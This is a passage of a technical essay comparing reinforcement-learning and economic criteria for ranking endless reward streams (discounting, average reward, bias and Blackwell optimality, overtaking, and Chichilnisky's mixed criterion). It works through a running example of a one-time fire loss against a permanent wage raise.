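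Reinhardt and colleagues suggest how large γ might be in engineering. If a process has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and γ is its chance of surviving each hour, γ is about 0.999998, or about 0.99995 per day. The effective horizon is then about 56 years. An agent with this discount factor would refuse both the raise and the contract, and would risk ruin.

Economists have studied the same ranking for endless sequences of generations. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) shows which principles lead to ranking such sequences by their long-run average. This ranking violates the ordinary Pareto principle, under which a sequence ranks higher if it is better for one generation and worse for none. If each day is a generation, the route without the fire is better in this way, yet the two routes have equal averages. Nakamura therefore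 uses a weaker principle, which requires a strict preference only when every generation is better off by at least some fixed amount. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous ranking can satisfy the ordinary principle and also treat any two generations equally, and weakening the principle is one way around this result.

Nakamura also reports a 2015 result by Jonsson and Voorneveld, who showed that any ranking with certain properties must place a sequence with a higher long-run average strictly above one with a lower average. An agent that follows such a ranking must accept the fire in exchange for the raise. The result does not cover sequences with equal averages, so it leaves open whether the agent would avoid the fire when both routes lead to the same wage.

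### Agents that always wait

An agent with no final date can lose out by waiting as well as by accepting a loss. In an example by Hutter, the agent receives nothing until it collects a reward, which it can do only once. The reward on day k is (k−1)/k, so it is 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. An agent that lives for m days should collect on day m. As m goes to infinity, so does the best day, and an agent that follows this limit always waits and never collects anything.

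In this example, the average-reward criterion ranks collecting and never collecting equally, because a single payment has no effect on the gain, which is 0 either way. The agent waits because its policy is the limit of the best policies for longer and longer lifetimes, and that limit is a bad policy for an endless lifetime.

Lattimore and Hutter show, for a slight variant of the example, that an agent with geometric discounting collects after a finite time. In Hutter's version, with discount factor γ, waiting until day k+1 is better than collecting on day k when γk²/(k²−1) > 1, that is, when k < 1/√(1−γ). The agent collects on day 10 if γ = 0.99 (day 11 is equally good) and on day 100 if γ = 0.9999. The collection day goes to infinity as γ approaches 1.

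Hutter's longer version, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, does involve the gain. After √l consecutive days of work, the agent can take l days of holiday. It gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off, for a total reward of 100. If it kept alternating two days of work with four days off, it would get only about 73. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first, and in the limit it works forever and never gets a reward.

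No repeating schedule is best here under average reward. Repeatedly working n days and then taking n² days off has a gain of n/(n+1), which increases with n. But an agent that works 1 day and takes 1 off, then works 2 and takes 4 off, then works 3 and takes 9 off, and so on, has a gain of 1. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) gives a similar formal example in an MDP with infinitely many states. Every stationary policy that doesn't randomise has a gain of either 0 or 1 − 1/i for some whole number i, but a policy that depends on the history has a gain of 1.

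The opposite case to the lazy agent is an agent with a repair that can always wait. Suppose faulty wiring reduces the agent's daily reward from 1 to 0.99 until the agent repairs it, and the repair subtracts 300 once. The gain is 1 if the agent repairs the wiring on any date, and 0.99 if it never does. The average-reward agent therefore has a reason to make the repair, but never to make it today, because repairing tomorrow gives the same gain. If it replans every morning and always schedules the repair for tomorrow, each plan is optimal, but it never repairs the wiring and earns 0.99 a day.

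A stationary policy can't schedule the repair for tomorrow, but it can make the repair with some fixed probability each day. Even a probability of one in a million gives a gain of 1. At that probability, the agent waits a million days on average and loses about 10,000 in the meantime, more than 30 times the cost of the repair.

A discounting agent repairs the wiring either immediately or never, because waiting one day always saves 300 × (1−γ) and loses 0.01. It makes the repair if its effective horizon is longer than 30,000 days. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a related problem in logic, in which each agent in an endless line leaves a button alone because it trusts that a later agent will press it, so the button is never pressed.

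### Offers that come back

A loss worth accepting once can become permanent if the agent keeps receiving the same offer. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory who can spend a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven afterwards. Each evening in Hell, he can put off going to Heaven by accepting another day in Hell for two more days in Heaven. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell.

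Suppose a day in Hell has a reward of −1, a day in Purgatory 0, and a day in Heaven 1. If the man stops after n offers, his total is n and his gain is 0. If he never stops, his gain is −1. A discounting agent with γ = 0.99 accepts 20 offers and declines the next, because by then it would have to wait too long for the additional days in Heaven.

Under average reward, the man is at least indifferent to each offer. With the fire, an agent can strictly prefer each step and still end up worse off. Suppose it can accept a fire every day, and the fires raise its daily reward by 0.01, then 0.005, then 0.0025, halving each time. An average-reward agent that treats each offer as the last accepts every fire, because each raise would increase the gain if no more fires followed. The raises add up to at most 0.02, so its daily reward approaches 1.02 − 1,000 = −998.98.

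An average-reward agent that compares whole policies would avoid this result, but it would still accept infinitely many fires. If it accepts them only on square-numbered days, it eventually gets every raise while the average loss per day from the fires falls to zero, so its gain is 1.02, the highest possible. A discounting agent with an effective horizon of a million days accepts four fires and then stops, because the fifth raise is worth only about 625.

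Arntzenius and colleagues argue that ordinary decision theory can handle the case of the man in Purgatory without a special rule against irrational sequences of decisions. They also argue that the ability to make binding commitments can save a perfectly rational agent from a sure loss. If the man could commit in advance to a fixed number of days in Hell, he would eventually reach Heaven.

### Fires that recur or become traps

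The two criteria often agree when the fires recur. Suppose a fire breaks out each day with probability p, so the expected loss is 1,000p a day. The average-reward agent signs the contract for 0.5 a day if 1,000p is more than 0.5, which means more than one fire every 2,000 days on average. The discounting agent compares 1,000p/(1−γ) with 0.5/(1−γ), so it signs under the same condition whatever its γ. Discounting reduces the losses and the payments in the same proportion because both now continue indefinitely.

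Dewanto and Gallagher call an MDP recurrent if every stationary policy keeps returning to every state. In such an MDP, the fire recurs under every stationary policy, so it always affects the gain.

A single fire that has a chance q of closing the business for good lowers the gain of its route to 1−q. The average-reward agent avoids the fire for any q above zero, and would pay any one-time toll to do so. If the fire also brings the raise, the gain is 1.01 × (1−q), which is above 1 when q is below about 0.0099. The agent therefore accepts almost a 1 per cent chance of ruin for a 1 per cent raise. If the two routes otherwise bring the same income, it prefers the fire to the one-in-a-million risk only when q is below one in a million.

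Hutter notes that some mistakes in the real world, such as losing an arm, can't be undone. Many real disasters probably have some chance of leading to a trap. An average-reward agent takes precautions against a one-time disaster only because of that chance, and ignores any loss it would recover from.

If fires recur and each has the same positive chance q of closing the business, the business survives n fires with probability (1−q)^n, which falls to zero as n grows. The gain is then 0, however small q is. This is true even if fires happen only on square-numbered days, which would leave the gain at 1 if there were no risk of closure.

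Suppose there is a fire every 10,000 days, starting on day 10,000, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of closing the business. On average, the business survives for about 27,000 years. The average-reward agent would still pay 0.99 a day forever to prevent the fires, since that leaves a gain of 0.01, while a business that eventually closes has a gain of 0. A discounting agent with γ = 0.99 would not pay even 0.5 a day, because the fires and any closure are so far off that discounting reduces their weight to almost nothing.

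## Do finer criteria than average reward take the loss into account?

An average-reward agent compares only gains, so when two routes lead to the same wage, it has no reason to choose the one without the fire. Several finer criteria also compare gains first, but add further tests to break ties between policies. The first of these tests, the bias, counts a one-time loss in full, so an agent that uses it avoids the fire when the wages are equal. If the fire brings any permanent raise, the gains differ, so the added tests don't apply and the agent still accepts the fire.

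### The bias counts the loss in full

The bias of a policy is the total reward it collects above or below its gain before it settles into its long-run pattern. From a starting state s,

h(s) = lim_{T→∞} E[(r_0 − g) + (r_1 − g) + … + (r_{T−1} − g)],

where g is the policy's gain from s. Sometimes this sum never settles. A policy that earns 2 and 0 on alternate days has a gain of 1, and its running sums alternate between 1 and 0. The bias is then the long-run average of the running sums, here 1/2.

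An agent that collects its wage every day has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. An agent that has one fire also has a gain of 1, but one term in its sum is −1,000, so its bias is −1,000. The bias is the same whether the fire happens on day 0 or day 1,000,000. An outage of 1,000 days also gives a bias of −1,000.

The bias is also the part of the discounted value that remains after we take out the gain. Write each reward as g + (r_t − g). The constant part has a discounted value of g/(1−γ). The other part is the sum of γ^t (r_t − g), in which every weight approaches 1 as γ does, so the sum approaches h. This gives

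v_γ(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + h(s) + e(γ),

where e(γ) goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to Blackwell's 1962 paper. For a fire on day 100, the last term is 1,000 × (1 − γ^100), the amount by which discounting reduces the loss. The expansion also explains why the normalised score loses sight of the fire. Multiplying by 1−γ turns the first term into g and shrinks the bias to nothing.

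A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest gain from every state and, among the policies that do, the highest bias. If the fire would happen today, both routes to the same wage have a gain of 1, but the safe route has a bias of 0 and the other has a bias of −1,000. The difference equals the loss from the fire, so a bias-optimal agent takes the safe route, even if it must pay a toll of up to 1,000.

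The bias settles other ties sensibly too. If preventing the fire lowers reward by 0.5 a day for 100,000 days, an average-reward agent is indifferent, but a bias-optimal agent compares −50,000 with −1,000 and refuses. It would prevent the fire if the reduction lasted fewer than 2,000 days. The bias also gives the agent with faulty wiring a reason to make the repair today. Under average reward, it could always leave the repair until tomorrow, but repairing on day k gives a bias of −300 − 0.01k, which falls with each day of delay.

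### From the gain to Blackwell optimality

The bias still ties a fire today with a fire in 100 days. In 1969 Arthur Veinott introduced a family of criteria that break such ties one after another. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

lim_{γ→1} [v_γ(π*) − v_γ(π)] / (1−γ)^n ≥ 0.

n starts at −1. Dividing by (1−γ)^(−1) means multiplying by 1−γ, so this first criterion compares gains. With n = 0, we take the limit of the difference in discounted value itself, which compares biases when the gains are equal. Each further increase of n by 1 divides by 1−γ once more, which magnifies differences that vanished at the previous step. The limits for the fire are as follows.

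| First option compared with second | n = −1 | n = 0 | n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fire, or a fire today | 0 | 1,000 | ∞ |
| Fire on day 100, or a fire today | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Fire today and a raise of 0.01 a day, or neither | 0.01 | ∞ | ∞ |

At n = 1, the agent prefers the later fire. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines the n = 1 score by computing a bias again, with the negative of the old bias as the reward. If a fire is due on day t, the old bias is −1,000 on each of the t+1 days up to and including the fire, and 0 afterwards. The new score is therefore 1,000 × (t+1), which rises with every day of delay. But the agent postpones the fire only if waiting doesn't make it bigger, because a larger fire lowers the old bias, which is compared first.

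Once the limit is positive at some n, it is infinite at every higher n, so a later test can never reverse the result of an earlier one. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) likewise states that an n-discount-optimal policy is also optimal for every smaller n. The policies that pass every test are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones, which are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes them as maximising the gain first, then the bias, then the higher terms. Veinott showed that in a finite MDP, a policy that passes the test at n equal to the number of states also passes all the others. Every finite MDP has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy.

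### A small raise still outweighs the fire

The tests work like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In the last row of the table, accepting the fire raises the gain from 1 to 1.01, so the comparison ends at n = −1. Accepting the fire also lowers the bias from 0 to −1,000.01, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

As calculated earlier, a discounting agent begins to accept this fire when γ passes about 0.99999, an effective horizon of about 100,000 days. A larger fire or a smaller raise moves this threshold closer to 1, but a Blackwell-optimal agent still accepts the fire, because Blackwell optimality requires only that some threshold below 1 exists.

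*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor", above which any policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell-optimal. The older definition gave a threshold above which one particular policy remains optimal. Another policy could still tie with that one at some discount factor above the threshold, so a program that solved the discounted problem there could return a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal. The new threshold rules out such ties, so anyone who knows a large enough γ can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem.

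Denis shows how hard it can be to find a suitable discount factor γ. An agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place where it can collect a reward of 1 at every step. If the small reward is 0.01, walking is better only when γ^H is greater than 0.01. For a walk of 1,000 steps, γ must be above about 0.9954, and for 100,000 steps, above about 0.99995. As the walk gets longer, the range of suitable values shrinks towards zero, so a search over a fixed list of discount factors will eventually miss it.

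Even a suitable γ may not be enough if the solution is approximate. Denis points out that a policy whose discounted value is almost optimal may not have the highest gain. In the raise example, with an effective horizon of 100,101 days, just past the threshold, accepting the fire is better by 1, while both options are worth about 100,000. An algorithm that is accurate to within 0.001 per cent may return either. An approximate solver can therefore refuse the fire where an exactly Blackwell-optimal agent would accept it, but only by chance, as a result of its approximation error.

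### Comparing running totals

The overtaking criterion also compares two endless streams, using their running totals. A policy is at least as good as another if its expected total eventually stays level or ahead, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero. The safe route ranks higher because it is ahead by 1,000 from the day of the fire onwards. In the choice with the raise, the agent that accepts the fire is behind for about 100,000 days and ahead every day after that, so accepting the fire ranks higher under this criterion too.

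Sometimes neither total stays ahead. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives an example in which an agent chooses once between two streams:

2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ….

If c is 1, the first stream is ahead by 1 after every odd number of steps and behind by 1 after every even number. The lead alternates in this way for any c between 0 and 2, so no policy is optimal under overtaking. Average reward is instead too permissive, since it allows the agent to choose the first stream even if c is a million.

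Averaging the running differences solves the problem. Here the average is 1 − c, so the agent should take the first stream if c is at most 1. This criterion, called average overtaking, goes back to a 1966 paper by Veinott, and in finite MDPs it selects the same policies as bias optimality. It also measures the loss from a delay. The second stream is the first postponed by one step, with c as compensation, and the two are equally good when c equals the long-run average reward. By the same rule, an outage that postpones a daily wage of 1 by d days counts as a loss of d.

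Is there some other criterion without discounting that would avoid the fire in both choices? Jonsson lists five conditions that one might impose:

- An improvement on any single day makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two days makes no difference.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both stop after n days, for every large enough n, then it is at least as good when they never stop.
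- Putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking.
- Adding the same stream to both doesn't change it either.

Average reward violates the first condition, while overtaking and average overtaking satisfy all five. Jonsson proves that a stationary policy that is the best stationary policy under any ranking satisfying all five is also the best under average overtaking. The proof uses the fact that every such ranking puts the stream with the higher long-run average first. The rankings in the 2015 result by Jonsson and Voorneveld do the same.

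If both streams stop after n days, the first, second and fifth conditions together rank them by total reward. From about day 100,000 on, the stream with the fire and the raise has the larger total, so by the third condition it is at least as good as the stream without them. It is also strictly better, because the same argument works for a raise of 0.005, and a raise of 0.01 improves on that every day. Any ranking in which a large enough fire outweighs a small permanent raise must therefore break one of the conditions. Discounting breaks the second, because it makes the value of a reward depend on the day it falls.

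Treating all days alike has another drawback. Jonsson cites a 2010 result by Luc Lauwers which implies that no one can explicitly define a ranking that satisfies the first two conditions and compares every pair of streams of 0s and 1s. However, average overtaking does compare all the streams that stationary policies generate in a finite MDP, including those from both choices about the fire.

### How far behind can an average-optimal agent fall?

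A stationary policy in a finite MDP has a finite bias, so if it has the best gain, its shortfall can't grow forever. A policy that changes over time may have no finite bias at all. Wang and Si measure such policies by their transient value, which is the long-run limit of

E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}] − T × (optimal average),

or its lowest limiting value if the difference keeps fluctuating. In their robust setting, the optimal average is the best that the agent can guarantee over the whole set of possible models, and the transient value is the lowest over that set. With a single known model, the agent on the safe route has a transient value of 0 and the agent that goes through the fire has −1,000.

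The transient value can't exceed the span of the bias, which is the difference between the bias of the best and the worst starting state. Wang and Si derive this from the optimality equation for the average reward. In any state, whatever action the agent takes, the amount it earns above the optimal average is at most the fall in bias that it should expect from the move. Adding up these falls over T steps leaves only the bias of the first state minus the expected bias of the last, and that is never more than the span. An agent can get ahead of the optimal average only by using up a good starting position. (In the robust case, the proof assumes that some model in the set attains the worst optimal average, and the span is the one for that model.)

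There is no matching limit in the other direction. Wang and Si show this with an MDP that has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1. Their policy uses a series of checkpoints, each at least twice as late as the one before. Between checkpoints it takes the good action first and then switches to the bad one, so that the bad action makes up one nth of all steps by the nth checkpoint. If the checkpoints are the powers of 2, the agent has taken the bad action about 52,000 times in its first million steps by the 20th checkpoint, and about 27 billion times in its first 1.1 trillion by the 40th. The share of bad actions falls from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and continues towards zero, so the policy is optimal under average reward. But their total number grows without limit, so the policy's transient value is minus infinity. Spacing the checkpoints further apart makes the shortfall grow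 faster.

Nothing in this example is unknown or irreversible, and the agent could earn 1 at every step. Requiring only an optimal average does not rule out this policy.

Wang and Si then build a policy whose shortfall stays within a fixed limit. The agent starts with a stationary policy that is optimal for the worst-case model, and runs a statistical test of whether the states it observes fit that model. If they don't, it switches to a general learning algorithm. The agent works in periods of 2, 4, 8, 16, … steps, and starts each one with the worst-case policy and a new test.

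The limit on the shortfall depends on how often the test raises a false alarm. In the jth period, the probability of a false alarm is at most 2^(−ζj), where the designer chooses ζ > 1. A false alarm can affect at most the period's 2^j steps, so the expected loss is at most 2^(−(ζ−1)j), and the sum of these losses over all periods is finite. If the true model is different, its optimal average reward is higher than the guaranteed one. The test detects the difference after a time that grows only in proportion to j, and the learning algorithm then gains more than the delay lost.

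With rewards between 0 and 1, the transient value is at least

−[2^ζ/(2^ζ−1)] × span − 1/(2^(ζ−1)−1).

Suppose the span is 1,000 and rewards range from −999 to 1, as they do with the fire. After rescaling, the formula allows a shortfall of about 2,333 at ζ = 2 and about 1,003 at ζ = 10. The guarantee therefore rules out an endless series of fires but allows one.

The result requires every model in the set to be weakly communicating, meaning the agent can move between all states except those it will eventually leave for good whatever it does. Only one model may attain the worst case. The worst-case policy must also either keep visiting every state or reveal any other model through the states it does keep visiting. Wang and Si believe a more complicated policy could do without this last condition, but that the limit might then also depend on how long the agent takes to reach those states.

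### Can an agent learn a finer criterion?

All of this assumes that the agent can tell whether two gains are equal. A learner has only estimates, and a difference in gain that is too small to detect can reverse the right choice. Boone and Tuynman begin with an example in which one unknown reward determines which of two policies is better, and no finite amount of data can establish that the two gains are exactly equal.

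They nevertheless construct an algorithm, HOPE, that finds the right policy in the long run. It tries actions at random, estimates the MDP from the results, and then applies the tests in order, starting with gain and then bias. HOPE works because after t steps it treats differences below t^(−1/4) as ties. This tolerance is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. The errors in the estimates shrink faster, roughly like 1/√t, so true ties end up within the tolerance. Real differences end up outside it because the tolerance itself shrinks to zero. For each n, the probability that HOPE recommends a policy that is not n-discount optimal goes to zero.

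According to Boone and Tuynman, a learning algorithm can stop after finitely many steps and declare its recommendation correct with a chosen level of confidence only if the MDP has a single Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if, judged by its own gain and bias, no action in any state leads to a higher gain, and no action that preserves the gain offers a higher sum of immediate reward and subsequent bias. If there are several Bellman-optimal policies, an arbitrarily small change to the MDP can make one of them the only policy with the highest gain, and another small change can do the same for a different one. A finite record of observations can't distinguish all these cases.

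The condition is the same for every n. Certifying a Blackwell-optimal policy is possible in exactly the MDPs where certifying a gain-optimal one is.

Whether a learner can settle on the safe route depends on why the wages are equal. If both routes lead to the same job, and going back to choose again costs something, the safe route is part of the only Bellman-optimal policy. A learner can become confident of this and stop. If the routes lead to two different jobs that happen to pay the same, it can never rule out that the job behind the fire pays slightly more. Boone and Tuynman suggest looking for nearly optimal policies instead. The learner would then not have to establish an exact tie, but someone would have to decide how much daily wage is worth giving up to avoid a fire, which none of Veinott's criteria specifies.

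Another practical drawback of HOPE is that it explores by choosing actions at random, regardless of the losses, so it will start fires to learn how large the losses from them are. The theorems assume a communicating MDP, in which the learner can always return to a choice and try again. This assumption excludes both traps and a fire that can happen only once.

Some algorithms improve the gain first and then the bias. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) credits Sridhar Mahadevan with the first such algorithm, in 1996, which had no guarantee of converging. The 2021 method adjusts a policy step by step to increase its gain. When the gain seems to have stopped rising, it increases the bias instead, with a penalty that keeps the policy among those with the highest gain. It assumes that every stationary policy ends up in a single set of recurring states, so the agent can't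 get stuck in one of several separate regions.

Yu and Heidt removed that restriction in October 2026. Their basic algorithm finds a policy with the highest gain in any finite MDP, including those with traps, but it can choose badly among policies that tie on gain. In one example, an agent can stay where it is or move once to another state, and it earns 0 forever in either state. The move brings a one-time reward of either 1 or −1. The algorithm builds the same simplified problem in both cases, so it may move even when the reward is −1. Another algorithm estimates the best achievable bias from discounted problems with γ near 1, then uses the basic algorithm to find a policy whose bias comes close to it. Yu and Heidt prove that its estimates converge with probability 1, and in their experiments it consistently earned more in the early steps than the basic version.

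Their algorithms need to know in advance which states each action can lead to, though not how likely each outcome is or what reward it brings. They may also need data from several runs or from a simulator, because an agent that enters a region it can't leave learns nothing more about the others. A simulator lets the learner observe the business burning down as often as it needs to, but an agent with only one run and no simulator may have to choose its route before it has seen how large the loss from a fire is.

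## Is it reasonable to ignore a finite loss or to discount a distant one?

Average reward and its refinements rank any permanent raise above any finite loss, while discounting gives almost no weight to a distant enough loss. Researchers have defended both positions, mostly with arguments about the treatment of dates and the length of lives. Few of these arguments mention disasters, but each has consequences for the fire and the trap.

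### Should every date count the same?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue against discounting in tasks that never end. A long-lived agent may never return to its starting state, so they see no reason to give extra weight to the rewards near the start. They also argue that no fixed discount factor γ is safe, because the γ needed depends on how long actions take to have consequences, as in Denis's example of the long walk, and the agent doesn't know this in advance. Dewanto and Gallagher found that even within one family of problems, the γ needed changes with the number of states and the size of the rewards. They ask whether it is ethical to run forever a policy that is suboptimal because someone chose the wrong criterion.

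These are good reasons not to choose γ for convenience, but they don't show that a finite loss should be ignored. The bias also doesn't use a discount factor, and it includes the full loss from the fire whenever the fire happens. The fire may break out in a state that the agent never revisits.

Naik and colleagues argue mainly from problems with too many states to list. An agent then follows a compact rule that can't represent every policy, so better behaviour in one state may mean worse behaviour in another. Discounting gives each policy a separate value for every starting state, so if one policy has a higher value in some states and a second policy in others, neither is best. Average reward avoids this by giving each policy a single score, in which each state counts in proportion to the time the agent spends there in the long run. That proportion is zero for a state where a fire can happen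 only once. If the compact rule can prevent the fire only by earning 0.0001 a day less ever after, the policy that allows the fire has the higher average reward. The discounted value from the starting state is also a single score, and it counts the fire, but Naik and colleagues reject it because it gives more weight to the early part of the agent's life.

Dewanto and Gallagher recommend average reward more narrowly, for recurrent MDPs, in which any fire would recur. For tasks that end, they add a state that sends the agent back to the start, so that the task repeats forever. A fire that happens once in each attempt then recurs and lowers the average. This suits an agent that practises in a simulator, but not one that has only one attempt.

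### Lives that end

Every real agent stops at some point. Over 40 years, or 14,600 days, a raise of 0.01 a day adds up to 146, far less than the 1,000 lost in the fire. An agent that maximised its average reward over those 40 years would therefore refuse the raise, although an agent that averages over an endless life accepts it.

A defender of the average-reward criterion can reply that an endless life is a convenient approximation to a long one. The approximation works if the life is much longer than the time the permanent daily gain takes to make up the loss, which is 100,000 days in this case. A designer therefore can't tell whether a life is long enough to treat as endless without knowing how large the losses might be.

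Control engineers such as Reinhardt and colleagues object that average reward ignores short-term costs. They add that this conflicts with basic economics, in which a gain now is usually worth more than the same gain later. In their view, bias optimality and discounting both resolve ties between policies, but only discounting gives the present more weight.

Engineers can also handle unacceptable outcomes separately, and Reinhardt and colleagues describe the common method of attaching an infinite penalty to any state that the system must never enter. An infinite penalty remains infinite when divided by any number of days, so even an average-reward agent would avoid the fire. But the agent would give up any finite amount of reward to remove the slightest chance of a fire. If some chance of fire is unavoidable, every policy has an infinite expected penalty, and the criterion can't rank them.

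### Discounting as the chance of survival

Discounting has a factual basis if γ is the chance that the agent survives each day, because the discounted loss from a fire is then the expected loss.

Interpreting γ as a survival probability justifies only the γ that matches the real hazard. If γ = 0.99 were the daily survival chance, a business would have a 2.6 per cent chance of lasting a year. In Reinhardt and colleagues' engineering example, the daily survival chance is about 0.99995, and a fire on day 1,000 has an expected loss of 952. A designer who used γ = 0.99 would value the same fire at a loss of 0.04.

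If the hazard is uncertain, there may be no single correct γ. Suppose the business's daily chance of closing is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Its chance of surviving 1,000 days is then about 0.45, because it will probably survive if the lower figure is correct. Discounting at the average of the two hazards would give a loss 1,000 days away a weight of only about 0.006.

The survival reading also fails if the agent's own actions change the hazard. Suppose a business has a daily survival chance of 0.9999, and cutting corners on safety would raise its daily earnings from 1 to 1.1 but double its daily chance of closing. Its expected lifetime earnings would fall from 10,000 to 5,500. An agent that keeps γ at 0.9999 in both cases would value staying safe at 10,000 and cutting corners at 11,000, so it would cut corners. γ should therefore cover only the dangers that the agent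 can't influence, and the model should treat closure as a trap.

It also matters whose survival γ measures. If a robot will probably break down within a year, a later fire is unlikely to damage it, but the building and the people in it may still be there. If they bear the loss, γ should reflect their chance of surviving until then.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) apply the survival reading to humanity in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*. They weight the welfare of each future generation by the chance that it will exist, given dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and the ageing of the sun. They assume that human action has a negligible effect on these dangers, but they also write that badly managed climate change could bring extinction closer. A model with a fixed extinction hazard can't represent a choice that changes that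 hazard.

### Ramsey's objection

Many discount rates give later welfare less weight simply because it comes later, regardless of the chance of survival. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called this practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Chichilnisky and colleagues make the same objection, pointing out that at a rate of 2 per cent a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts half as much as an identical life that begins today.

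The objection concerns welfare rather than money. If people will be richer later, it can be reasonable to give less weight to money they lose then, because they will need it less. If a disaster will make them poorer, then by the same reasoning their losses should get more weight than present ones.

Ramsey's objection doesn't support average reward either. His own method takes the highest rate of enjoyment a community can reach or approach, which he calls Bliss, and adds up the shortfall from it over all time. If Bliss is a wage of 1, the fire causes a total shortfall of 1,000 no matter when it happens. If accepting the fire gets the agent the raise, Bliss is 1.01. An agent that refuses then falls short by 0.01 a day forever, which adds up to an infinite shortfall, so it should accept the fire, as it would under bias optimality.

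Chichilnisky and colleagues report that Kenneth Arrow adopted the economist Tjalling Koopmans's argument that, without discounting, early generations would have to make excessive sacrifices. Under Ramsey's rule, for example, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Accepting a loss of a billion today for a raise of 0.01 a day is the same kind of sacrifice. Discounting limits such sacrifices, but it does so by giving later welfare less weight.

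Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would ever sweep away the community's savings. He considered future wars and earthquakes his most serious omission. He warned that a very low interest rate could not adequately account for them, because they destroy capital as well as interest.

Discounting gives almost no weight to a trap that is far enough away. At 5 per cent a year, a dollar due in 200 years is worth about 1/17,300 of a dollar today. If world output stayed at $30 trillion a year, roughly its level in the mid-1990s, all the output lost from year 200 on would be worth about $36 billion today, or about 0.1 per cent of one year's output. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) writes that at the same rate, preventing the destruction of the earth in 200 years would be worth no more than an apartment, which is too low.

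### Two dictatorships

Chichilnisky turned both complaints into axioms for ranking endless streams of welfare. A criterion is a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no change to either stream can reverse the ranking. It is a "dictatorship of the future" if no change to any finite number of early dates can reverse a ranking. Her axioms rule out both. She also requires a criterion to compare every pair of streams and to rank a stream higher if any one generation becomes better off.

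Discounting is a dictatorship of the present because the total weight on all dates after a given day becomes as small as we like if that day is late enough. At γ = 0.99, an agent would rather have a fire every day from day 459 onwards than a single fire today, because the discounted loss is 992 for the endless fires and 1,000 for the single one. The proof requires bounded rewards. If the loss from a fire could keep growing by more than about 1 per cent a day, later fires would have a larger discounted loss than earlier ones.

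The average-reward criterion is a "dictatorship of the future", meaning that rewards over any finite period don't affect how it ranks policies. An agent that maximises average reward would accept a fire every day for a million years in return for any permanent increase in average reward afterwards.

### A criterion that mixes the two

Chichilnisky proves that adding a discounted sum to a measure of the long run gives a criterion that satisfies all her conditions. The discounted sum responds to every date, and the long-run measure responds to the endless future. She also proves that any criterion that satisfies her conditions has this form if it is continuous and trades one generation's welfare for another's at a rate that doesn't depend on how well off those generations are.

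Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource conservation across generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky model*, use a version with explicit weights. For a stream of daily rewards with a long-run average, it becomes

W = (1−a) × (1−γ)v_γ + a × g,

where a is the weight of the long run, between 0 and 1. The factor 1−γ puts both parts on the scale of a daily wage. With γ = 0.99 and a = 0.1, the fire and the trap lower the scores as follows.

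| Loss | Fall in (1−γ)v_γ | Fall in g | Fall in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire today | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Fire on day 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Trap today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trap on day 1,000 | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.1 |

The mixed criterion counts a fire today, which average reward ignores, and a distant trap, which discounting nearly ignores. But it gives almost no weight to a distant fire, because the fire is too late to affect the discounted part much and too brief to affect the average. A society that used this criterion would protect its descendants from permanent decline but not from a terrible century followed by a full recovery.

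Under the mixed criterion, unlike under bias optimality, an agent can refuse a permanent raise that requires a loss today. It accepts the loss only if it is less than about 1/((1−a)(1−γ)) times the daily raise. This limit is 111 times the raise at a = 0.1, compared with 100 times under discounting alone. The agent would accept the fire for 0.01 a day only if a were above 0.999.

Chichilnisky's example is a forest that an economy needs in order to produce anything. Unless people limit their cutting for the first N periods, the trees die out K periods later, and welfare is zero from then on. For every discount factor, there are values of N and K for which the best discounted plan destroys the forest, while a criterion with enough weight on the long run preserves it. In the wage example, suppose an agent can avoid a trap on day 1,000 by paying 0.5 a day for the first 100 days. At γ = 0.99, a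 discounting agent refuses, because it values the payments at 31.7 and the trap at 0.004. Under the mixed criterion, the agent pays if a is above about 0.24, so it would still refuse at a = 0.1. The axioms require only that a lie strictly between 0 and 1, so they allow either result.

Chichilnisky (2009) shows in *Avoiding extinction* that maximising a criterion of this kind is equivalent to maximising discounted welfare subject to a long-run survival condition. The condition rules out the trap, but discounting alone still determines how much the fire counts.

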